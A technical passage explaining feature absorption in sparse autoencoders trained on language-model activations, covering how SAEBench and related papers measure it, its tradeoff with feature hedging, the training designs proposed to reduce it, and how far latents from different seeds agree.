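"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including those for Qwen and Llama. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0, and it varied greatly from letter to letter. The theory of absorption predicts this effect of width.

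The effect of L0 is harder to interpret because the absorption rate doesn't count false positives. A latent that activated on every token would have an absorption rate of zero but be useless as a detector. At high L0, the main latents do activate on many wrong tokens, so part of the fall in absorption may come from latents becoming less selective. It would be a mistake to choose an SAE by its absorption rate without also checking its precision, the share of activations that are correct.

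The procedure also stops working in Gemma 2 2B's later layers. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the letter from the token "dog" to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating a latent at "dog" after that point has almost no effect, so the measured absorption rate would be near zero even if absorption were common. Chanin and colleagues report results only for layers 0 to 17, though they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

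Even in the early layers, the rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out tokens where the main latent is still weakly active, and tokens where several latents share the absorbed feature and none clearly dominates. Chanin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to prove that absorption exists, and clear cases are enough for that. Comparing SAEs requires a more complete count.

### How SAEBench changed the score

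SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, includes a revised absorption score. Karvonen and colleagues inspected examples by hand and found that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were partial, shared among several latents, or both. They therefore replaced the ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe direction each latent supplies. The revised score can also be computed at every layer.

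Let p be the probe direction with length one. A latent with activation z and decoder direction d contributes z(d·p). M is the total contribution of the main latents, and A is the total contribution of the other latents that point towards p. The score applies to tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If M is at least as large as x·p, the amount of the probe direction in the original activation x, the main latents account for the whole feature and the token scores 0. Otherwise,

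absorption score = A / (A + M)

The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

In the earlier example of partial absorption, the parent latent supplied 0.22 of the parent and the child latent supplied 0.78. This does not count as absorption under the original rate, because the parent latent is active. The revised score is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22), or 78%.

The revised score needs no ablation, so it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed direction. It is also much more inclusive. The formula can set a minimum cosine similarity, a minimum contribution and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list turn off all three, so every latent that points even slightly towards the probe direction adds to A.

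The revised score can be positive without any absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a correct latent for the parent and another for the child, both fully active, and the child's true direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the parent's. If the probe points along the parent's direction and both features have a strength of one, M is 1 and A is 0.1, so the score is 9%. If the child is five times as strong, the score is 33%. Some such overlap is normal in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. The revised score is therefore better suited to comparing SAEs trained on the same activations than to estimating how many tokens are absorbed.

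*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses stricter settings, counting at most three absorbing latents per token and requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.1. Only about 0.3% of random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would meet that threshold. Because settings differ, two papers can report quite different SAEBench absorption scores for the same SAE.

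### Where absorption and reconstruction disagree

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. They trained the SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, so differences in the data cannot explain the results.

Three of the designs are new to this report. A Gated SAE calculates whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. P-annealing starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into one that is closer to a count of active latents. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, so the smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The table compares the designs on Gemma 2 2B at a width of about 65,000.

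| Design | Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1st | More than Matryoshka, less than ReLU |
| TopK | 2nd | More than Matryoshka, less than ReLU |
| JumpReLU | 3rd | More than Matryoshka, less than ReLU |
| Gated | 4th | More than P-annealing, less than ReLU |
| Matryoshka | 5th | Least |
| P-annealing | 6th | Less than Gated |
| ReLU | 7th | Most |

The ReLU SAE is worst on both reconstruction and absorption, so better reconstruction does not always come with more absorption. But a researcher who chose by reconstruction would pick BatchTopK and reject Matryoshka, the design with the least absorption. They would also prefer Gated to P-annealing, although P-annealing consistently had less absorption.

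Matryoshka SAEs have an advantage in the usual range of L0, from about 40 to 200. Above 200, they were often no better than the other designs across the benchmark. Differences in loss recovered also shrink at higher L0, where most designs other than ReLU and P-annealing perform about equally well.

As the dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered generally improved for every design, but absorption worsened for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Among the SAEs they trained themselves, the wide ones were trained on no more data than the narrow ones, so undertraining could explain part of the effect of width.

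Automated interpretability scores also improved with width. For these scores, a language model describes a latent from text that activates it, then predicts which of 14 new sequences will activate it. Four of the sequences are chosen because they activate the latent, and the other ten are random. A token that the latent should activate on but doesn't can appear only by chance, in one of the random sequences. The description of a latent can therefore become less complete even as the latent gets easier to describe.

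### What a spelling test can establish

The first-letter test covers only the few latents related to spelling, out of many thousands in a dictionary. It also requires a model that can spell. Absorption results on Pythia-160M differed substantially from those on Gemma, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to weaker representations of spelling in small models. This makes absorption scores hard to compare across models.

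The test also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however often it appears in ordinary text. If the words with their own latents are mostly common ones, the absorption rate understates how often the general latent fails in ordinary text. Suppose 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary start with some letter and 50 of them are absorbed. The absorption rate is 5%, but if those 50 tokens account for 40% of the occurrences of tokens starting with that letter, the general latent misses 40% of the occurrences.

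The tests also depend on the 0.03 threshold to separate absorption from splitting. If a letter were divided evenly among 64 latents, the splitting test would miss the split and count only one of them as a main latent. The other 63 would then look like absorbing latents, and the revised score would be about 98%. This score would be misleading because the dictionary has no general latent for that letter. Before interpreting a high score as absorption, researchers therefore need to check that the main latent covers most of the concept.

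A more basic assumption is that "starts with S" is a single feature of the network. A probe can find a direction that separates the labelled tokens even if the network has no such feature. Chanin (2026) allows for this when building artificial test data in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, suggesting that a concept such as "is the letter L" might combine two features, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. The ablations on "short" are good evidence that the model uses the S direction on that token, but they don't establish that every letter has one direction that works the same way on all its tokens. The revised score doesn't use ablations, so it lacks even this evidence.

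The reliability of the absorption score is also uncertain. Chanin repeated six of SAEBench's other evaluations with different random seeds and found that many were too noisy to separate similar SAEs. When he compared four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that were unlikely to be due to chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. He left absorption out because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality, so the audit gives no margin of error for it. Karvonen and colleagues report gaps of 30–40% between Matryoshka and the other designs on their clearest scores, including absorption. Gaps of that size are unlikely to be noise, but a difference of a few percent between two variants of one design is less trustworthy.

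### Tests on other hierarchies

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test from letters to families of concepts, but still uses a probe, which needs labels. The set-based framework of Zhang and colleagues needs labels but no probe. They define a latent as detecting a concept if it is active on all the concept's inputs, except for a set with zero probability. The share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is inactive measures how far it falls short of this definition. This measure is simple and works at any layer, but it does not distinguish absorption from other reasons for missing a case, such as a threshold that is too high.

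In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of image models. They used neither labels nor a probe, and looked for parent–child pairs among the latents by checking which latents were active whenever another one was. They used 500,000 images to find the pairs and another 500,000 to evaluate them.

Grandien and colleagues distinguish two forms of absorption. In hard absorption, the parent latent is inactive when the child latent is active, as with "short". In soft absorption, both are active, but the parent's activation is weaker when the child's is stronger. Partial absorption has this effect because a more active child also supplies more of the parent's direction. They measure hard absorption by how often the parent is active when the child is, and soft absorption by the rank correlation between the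 parent's activation and that of its strongest child. A faithful hierarchy should give a clearly positive correlation, but an ordinary TopK SAE gave a low one. Matryoshka designs had less hard absorption but were still prone to soft absorption. The pattern was similar across three image models, which suggests that the cause lies in the SAEs.

This evidence is useful because it involves no spelling or language. However, the method finds a pair only if the parent latent is usually active when the child is, so it misses the most severe cases of hard absorption, in which the parent is always inactive on its child. A low correlation can also occur without absorption. In one of the paper's examples, an image may show an egg clearly without showing whether it came from a chicken, so a strong egg activation and a weak chicken activation would both be correct.

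Co-activation tests can also find spurious pairs. *Tree SAE* describes a latent that is active on about 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Many other latents were active only when it was, so the test counted them all as its children. The test also paired a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", with a child that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the decoder directions of both latents to align with the child concept's direction. The paper estimates that direction by training a linear probe, which brings back some of the dependence on probes that co-activation tests avoid.

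None of these alternatives provides both an independent label for the parent feature and evidence that the model uses it. The first-letter task is narrow, but it provides both in the early layers, and it remains the strongest evidence that absorption in a language model hides information the model relies on. The image experiments make it less likely that the problem is specific to spelling, but they don't show how common it is elsewhere.

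### Latents as detectors

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. This can reveal false positives, where the latent activates without the concept, but not false negatives, where the concept is present and the latent's activation is zero, because those inputs are never among the strongest. For example, the strongest inputs for latent 6510 could all be words that start with S even if the latent never activates on "short".

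Top examples can also hide false positives. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a latent that responded to particular words, such as "sharing" and "students", whether or not the text contained reasoning, even though its top examples read like someone working through a problem. The statement "Collecting data happens first", which contains no reasoning, activated it strongly. Researchers can find such errors by writing new sentences that use the same words without reasoning. False negatives are harder to find because the exceptions that absorption creates look arbitrary, and researchers can't tell from the latent's description which inputs to try.

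Checking random texts on which a latent is inactive helps find missed cases only when the concept is common. If a concept occurs in one text out of 100,000 and the latent misses a fifth of those texts, about one in 500,000 of the texts checked would be a missed case.

Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma reports for a token by setting the original letter's latent to zero and raising the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs, from layers 7 to 9, this worked well on average, but it changed Gemma's answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would have this effect, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing on a token where it is already inactive. Latents that represent the letter poorly would also produce uneven results.

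With labelled examples, a researcher can directly measure how many cases a latent misses and add the latents that absorbed the concept. But the same labels are enough to train a linear probe, and on the first-letter task the probe was a better detector than any single latent in any SAE tested. SAEs are more useful for concepts that nobody has labelled, but without labels a researcher cannot directly measure how many cases a latent misses.

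## Training methods that reduce absorption, and what they cost

A dictionary with absorption can have a lower loss than one without it, so better optimisation won't remove absorption. A training method has to change either the loss or the codes the SAE can form. Tying the encoder to the decoder changes the possible codes but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Most later proposals keep the encoder and decoder separate and change the loss or build a hierarchy into training. The Matryoshka SAE is the most thoroughly tested of these proposals and has the least absorption of the designs in SAEBench.

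### Nested dictionaries

In an ordinary SAE, a general latent can be inactive on some of its cases because a specific latent is always there to supply the missing direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, take that help away in part of the loss. They put the latents in order and require the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the input alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full width mₙ. The sets nest like Russian dolls, which gives the design its name. If x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the decoder bias, the loss is

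‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖² + αL_aux

where L_aux is the AuxK loss for dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B the five sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The SAE encodes each input once, applies BatchTopK once, and adds up the reconstruction group by group. A latent among the first 2,048 therefore contributes to all five reconstructions, and one in the last group only to the largest.

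Suppose the latent for "female name" is in the first group and the one for "Lily" is in the fourth. If the "female name" latent is inactive on "Lily", only the last two of the five reconstructions contain the female-name direction, so the error terms for the first three rise.

In the four-feature experiment, the parent occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%, and absorption lowered the loss for any positive sparsity penalty λ. Adding an inner level that contains only the parent latent penalizes absorption. When both features are present, the inner reconstruction has a squared error of 1 under the faithful code, because the child is missing, and 2 under the absorbed code, because both are missing. Since this happens on 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average error. With an L1 penalty at both levels, absorption also reduces the average penalty by about 0.08λ, so the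 absorbed code has the lower loss only if λ is above about 0.63.

Nesting gives no protection against absorption when parent and child are in the same group, because every reconstruction then includes both latents or neither. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new group sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes place a boundary between any two latents. On Gemma, the fixed sizes scored slightly better, so they used those.

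### What nesting gains and loses

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial 20-dimensional data with a known tree of features, using 20 latents. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE kept the parent latents active and learned directions close to the true ones.

The next experiment used a small four-layer language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had a latent for each of these names, but its latent for female names still activated on both.

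The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%, a relative increase of about 7%. At higher L0, the two designs damaged the model's predictions about equally. Training took about 50% longer.

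The measurements of absorption and of latents per letter both come from the spelling task, which Bussmann and colleagues list as a limitation, so their other tests are important. With one-latent probes on 35 classification tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity. They also led by a wide margin on two tests that involve switching off latents. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), Bussmann and colleagues trained a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman, then switched off the latents for gender and measured how much better the classifier identified the profession. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they switched off the latents for one concept and checked whether only the probe for that concept got worse.

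Based on these results, the benefit probably extends beyond spelling, although nearly all of them come from one language model. Nesting also does not determine which general latents the SAE learns. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the loss does not guarantee the same useful latents in another training run or at another sparsity.

### Feature hedging

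The small inner levels also make latents more likely to mix correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that squared error favours this mixing when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own.

The simplest case is an SAE with one latent, a parent with direction u and a child with the perpendicular direction v. Let the parent occur alone on a share p of inputs and with the child on a share q, always with strength one. One might expect the best latent to point along u and ignore the child. Instead, let it tilt by an angle θ towards v, with the same direction in the encoder and decoder and no bias. The squared error is then sin²θ when the parent is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present, so the average is

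p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest where tan 2θ = 2q/p, so the best angle is zero only if the child never occurs. With p = 20% and q = 5%, as in the four-feature experiment, the best angle is 13.3 degrees.

| | Latent along u | Latent tilted by 13.3° |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, parent alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Squared error, parent alone | 0 | 0.05 |
| Activation, both present | 1.00 | 1.20 |
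| Squared error, both present | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Average squared error | 0.050 | 0.038 |

Tilting the latent introduces a small error on the common input but greatly reduces the error on the rare one. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE with these probabilities, its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent in both the encoder and decoder, close to the 0.24 given by the formula.

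A stronger L1 penalty does not help here, because the latent is active on the same inputs whether or not it tilts, so tilting leaves L0 unchanged. If the child can also occur without the parent but is more common with it, tilting makes the latent active on some inputs that contain only the child. In the paper's experiment, a strong enough penalty prevented hedging in this case. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent acquires a negative component of the second feature, and the penalty again has no effect. With two latents, the SAE recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated pairs perfectly. A strict parent and child would instead show absorption once each had its own latent.

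Hedging and absorption therefore have almost opposite properties:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low squared error |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy, or close to one | Any correlation |
| Latents available | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Wider dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it better |
| Parent latent's encoder | Gains a negative part of the child | Gains a positive part of the child |
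| Parent latent's decoder | Stays correct | Gains a positive part of the child |

Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore causes more hedging. A language model very probably has more features than any SAE has latents, and most features correlate with some others, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in real SAEs.

To measure hedging, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. For comparison, they continued training the same SAEs without the new latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. The hedging degree is how much the old latents' decoder directions differ between the two versions along the directions of the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions. Absorption leaves the parent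 latent's decoder unchanged, so it should not affect this measure.

Across SAE widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. In one example that fits the theory well, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for these links and others.

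The random-direction baseline may be too low. Language model activations vary more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and any changes in the old ones would tend to follow those directions. They could therefore overlap more than random directions would, even without hedging. This makes the trend with width more informative than the fact that no SAE reached zero.

### Balancing the two errors

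The innermost level in the Gemma experiment of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well inside the range where Chanin and colleagues measured heavy hedging. This level also has to reconstruct the input on its own, so its latents can reduce the reconstruction error by including parts of features that only later groups represent. A Matryoshka SAE therefore reduces absorption somewhat but increases hedging.

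Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two errors push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, and proposed balancing them so that they cancel. Their balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies the loss of each level m by a coefficient β(m). Setting every coefficient to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all except the outermost level's coefficient to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

They tested this on a parent feature present on 25% of inputs, with three child features that each occurred on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner level had a single latent. With β = 0, the parent latent's encoder contained negative parts of the children, and with an extremely large β it contained positive parts. At β = 0.25, the parent latent was nearly perfect. Training started from the correct dictionary, so the experiment tests whether the SAE stays there under this loss, not whether training would find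 that dictionary.

A single coefficient cannot always balance absorption and hedging for every child feature. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best coefficient was about 0.17, which still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a separate coefficient for each latent might work better.

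For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's coefficient to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiplier of 0.75, the coefficients run from 0.32 for the smallest level to 1 for the largest. Averaged over ten seeds, a multiplier of about 0.75 outperformed the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on one-latent classification, TPP and splitting, and absorption stayed low. But SCR kept improving at higher multipliers. SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same property, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the disagreement. The case for balancing is reasonable, but the best coefficients depend on the test.

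### Choosing the wrong L0

An SAE can run short of latents because it is too narrow or because too few latents are allowed to be active. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that a badly chosen L0 can itself make latents mix features. A small calculation shows why this is plausible.

TopK can favour latents that tilt away from their features even when the dictionary has enough latents for all the features. In a simple case, two features have perpendicular directions and the dictionary has one latent for each, but TopK allows only one latent to be active. Each feature occurs alone on a share p of inputs, and both occur together on a share q. When both occur, the active latent can represent only part of the vector. If each latent tilts by θ towards the other feature, the average squared error is 2p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ), which is lowest where tan 2θ = q/p. If each feature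 occurs alone on 10% of inputs and both occur together on 5%, the best tilt is 13.3 degrees.

Allowing two active latents removes this pressure but still permits wrong decoder directions. If the two directions turn slightly away from each other, u, v and u + v are all still positive combinations of them. A suitable encoder can therefore reconstruct every input perfectly with the wrong directions, using two latents where one would do. TopK with k = 2 does not penalise the extra latent, so setting L0 too high leaves mixing unpenalised, while setting it too low rewards mixing.

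In SAEs for Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found that a very low L0 seemed to increase hedging under BatchTopK, but the effect was small compared with that of width. This is weaker evidence against the calculation than it seems, because the hedging degree detects parts of features that had no latent before the SAE was extended, whereas the calculation concerns mixing between features that each already have a latent.

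The right L0 for a language model is unknown, because it depends on how many features an average input contains. Anyone who compares designs at an L0 of 40 therefore implicitly assumes that 40 suits all of them.

### A penalty across inputs

The C2R method of Jin and colleagues keeps the dictionary flat and adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and treats each latent's activations across the batch as a vector. The penalty for a pair is the sum of the two vectors' lengths times the squared cosine similarity between the decoder directions, or zero if that similarity is negative.

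A batch of 100 inputs from the four-feature experiment illustrates the difference from L1. The parent feature appears alone in 20 inputs and with the child feature in five.

| | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | 30 | 27.1 |
| Length of parent latent's activations | √25 = 5.00 | √20 = 4.47 |
| Length of child latent's activations | √5 = 2.24 | √10 = 3.16 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 7.24 | 7.63 |

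L1 favours the absorbed code, whereas the sum of lengths favours the faithful one. But as the child latent takes over a larger fraction δ of the parent, the sum first falls, to 7.07 at δ = 1/3, and then rises. Below this turning point, the lengths alone would encourage a little more absorption. Jin and colleagues derive the turning point and found that 88% of 4,555 absorbed pairs in their SAEs were beyond it.

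The similarity weight removes this weakness in the example. The faithful directions are perpendicular, so their weight and penalty are zero, while the fully absorbed pair has a cosine similarity of 0.71 and a weight of 0.5. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from pushing similar directions apart, which an earlier method, OrtSAE, does directly. The weight is necessary in practice, because without it the score for preserving the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

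The table compares the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 100 are active on average. The absorption and prediction scores are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. A prediction score of 1 means that inserting the SAE leaves the model's output unchanged.

| Method | Absorption | Prediction score | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
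| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.962 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.962 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.963 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.960 | 0.117 | 0.037 |

C2R cuts absorption by about two thirds without harming predictions. The Matryoshka SAE has less absorption than C2R, also on Llama 3 8B (0.035 against 0.041), although one passage of the paper describes C2R's absorption as the best. C2R had the lowest score on Qwen3 8B, but even BatchTopK scored only 0.007 there, so the scores differ little. C2R may not have less absorption than OrtSAE, since their intervals overlap.

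C2R also scores best on a measure of composition, the average similarity of each decoder direction to its nearest neighbour. Its penalty directly reduces that quantity, as OrtSAE's does, so this result isn't independent evidence that its latents are better. The SCR and TPP results are independent evidence, because the training doesn't target those metrics and neither involves spelling.

The main risk is that the penalty could suppress pairs of real features that have similar directions because their meanings are related. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Choosing the penalty's strength also involves a tradeoff. Doubling it from their chosen value lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043, but it also lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952.

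### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Nesting encourages general latents to stay active but does not record which specific latents belong to them. *Tree SAE* assigns each latent in a later layer of the dictionary to one parent in an earlier layer, or to none. It sets a child latent to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, much like a Matryoshka SAE's loss.

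This prevents an assigned child from being active when its parent is not. Partial absorption can still occur, because even a very weak parent activation allows the child to be active. Absorption can also occur if the tree puts the absorbing latent under the wrong parent.

A fixed tree would leave many children attached to parents that rarely activate, so training periodically moves dead children to other parents. For each parent, it sums the loss on the inputs where that parent is active, then assigns the children to maximize the smallest loss per child. The trained SAEs still had many more dead latents than other designs.

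In tests on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE roughly matched a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations better. It also had more parent–child pairs in which both decoder directions were among the five most similar to a probe for the child concept. The same paper introduced this criterion, and the training loss encourages the alignment it measures, so the result is weaker evidence of usefulness than an independent test would provide. The paper measured absorption only on the first-letter task, in a small model that may represent spelling weakly.

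In a tree, each latent can have only one parent, although "Lily" could reasonably belong under both female names and flowers. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, let a latent have any number of parents and alternate between inferring the graph and retraining the dictionary. One step explicitly undoes absorption by splitting the child's decoder direction into a multiple of each parent's direction and a remainder, then adding the parent parts to the parents' activations. For the absorbed pair in the four-feature experiment, the child latent has an activation of 1.41 along (u + v)/√2. The step would recover the faithful code, with an activation of 1 for the parent and 1 for the child.

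Shen and colleagues report that this step substantially reduces absorption. But the method accepts a set of parents only if they are active on most inputs where the child is active. Like other co-activation tests, it would therefore miss complete absorption, so it seems better suited to repairing partial absorption.

The Matching Pursuit SAE, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), is another hierarchical design, but it has no separate encoder matrix. It picks the latent whose decoder direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. In the comparison on GPT-2 small, it reconstructed better than any other design but had more absorption and splitting than plain TopK. Greedy selection does not prevent absorption in the simple case either. If the dictionary contains u and (u + v)/√2, the input u + v matches the second direction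 exactly, so the procedure reconstructs it without using the parent latent, u.

### A check against known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so none of these tests can show whether a dictionary contains them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead uses artificial activations built from known features, at a more realistic scale than earlier experiments. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 hierarchies, in which at most one child of each parent can occur at a time. Features are also correlated across hierarchies, and some are far more common than others. The average input contains 34 features.

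The SAEs had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, and were trained at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds each. Two scores measure how well the SAEs recover the true features. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The second treats each latent as a detector of the true feature it most resembles and averages the F1 scores.

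Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both, despite explaining less variance than most of the others. Matching Pursuit SAEs again reconstructed well without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to interference between overlapping directions. After matching pursuit has removed the strongest features, it can reduce the error further by selecting latents that happen to fit the remaining interference, even if the features they represent are absent.

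This is the best available evidence that the Matryoshka SAE's advantage is real. The design does best on SAEBench's tests of latents, and it also recovers the most accurate features here, where the data contain no spelling task or probe. The results also confirm that reconstruction quality is a poor indicator of feature recovery, even when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly.

The hierarchy in the data suits a method that learns general features first, so the result doesn't show how well nesting works when features have little hierarchy. Both recovery scores average over latents, so they leave out the 12,288 or more features that have no latent. At low L0 the Matryoshka SAEs did worse, apparently because of dead latents, and no design recovered the features perfectly at any setting. The main comparison included ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs,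 but not C2R, Tree SAE or the graph method, whose gains still need to be tested against known features.

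## How far dictionaries trained from different random seeds agree

A researcher can also check a dictionary without labels or known features by training the same SAE again with different random starting weights, set by the seed, and comparing the two sets of latents. If both runs recover the features that the network uses, they should learn the same latents. If the latents differ, some of them depend on chance, but matching latents could still be wrong because every run could make the same mistake.

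### Matching the latents

Swapping two latents in an SAE, along with their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The order of the latents is therefore arbitrary, and latent 500 in one SAE need not resemble latent 500 in another. Before comparing two SAEs, a researcher has to decide which latents correspond.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other SAE, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every latent once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The number of possible pairings grows as the factorial of the width, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all.

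The two methods can disagree even in the colour plane, where red points at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Suppose run A learns latents for red (0 degrees), orange (30) and blue (240), while run B learns scarlet (20), lime (90) and blue (240). Their cosine similarities are:

| | Scarlet (B) | Lime (B) | Blue (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (A) | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Orange (A) | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
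| Blue (A) | −0.77 | −0.87 | 1.00 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both red and orange with scarlet, and the average similarity is 0.97. One-to-one matching can use scarlet only once. Pairing it with orange, its closest match, would leave red with lime and give a total similarity of 1.98. Pairing it with red leaves orange with lime and gives a total of 2.44, so the algorithm chooses this pairing, and the average is 0.81. If a latent needs a similarity of 0.7 to count as shared, nearest-neighbour matching counts all three latents in run A and one-to-one matching counts two. The nearest-neighbour average also depends on the direction of matching. It is 0.97 from run A to run B and 0.83 from run B to run A.

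With real SAEs, the choice of matching method makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that both methods gave the same similarity for the vast majority of latents. The exceptions were mostly latents whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent.

### When only the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a transformer layer) in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

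By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor matches, so the threshold is less arbitrary than it would be if they were evenly spread. Where the encoder and decoder matchings gave different partners, the average similarity was 0.33. This is above chance, since a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.15 with the nearest of 32,768 others. However, random directions may be too low a baseline here, as they may be for the hedging degree.

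Paulo and Belrose added seven more runs, for nine in total, and about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of lacking a match in any one run, independently across runs, only about 1% would lack a match in all eight. Some latents are therefore much more repeatable than others. The number of latents found in only one run fell slowly as seeds were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are too few to establish where it would level off.

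The lowest agreement came from Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. With Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose also varied the settings:

- Increasing the width lowered the shared fraction.
- Increasing k also lowered it.
- Training for longer raised it.
- Agreement was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

Wide SAEs may agree less partly because they are less fully trained. With the same number of training tokens, a wider SAE has more latents to train, and each activates less often on average. Agreement also decreased as k rose, although absorption usually decreases as L0 rises, which is evidence against absorption as the main cause of disagreement.

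### Unshared latents can have clear explanations

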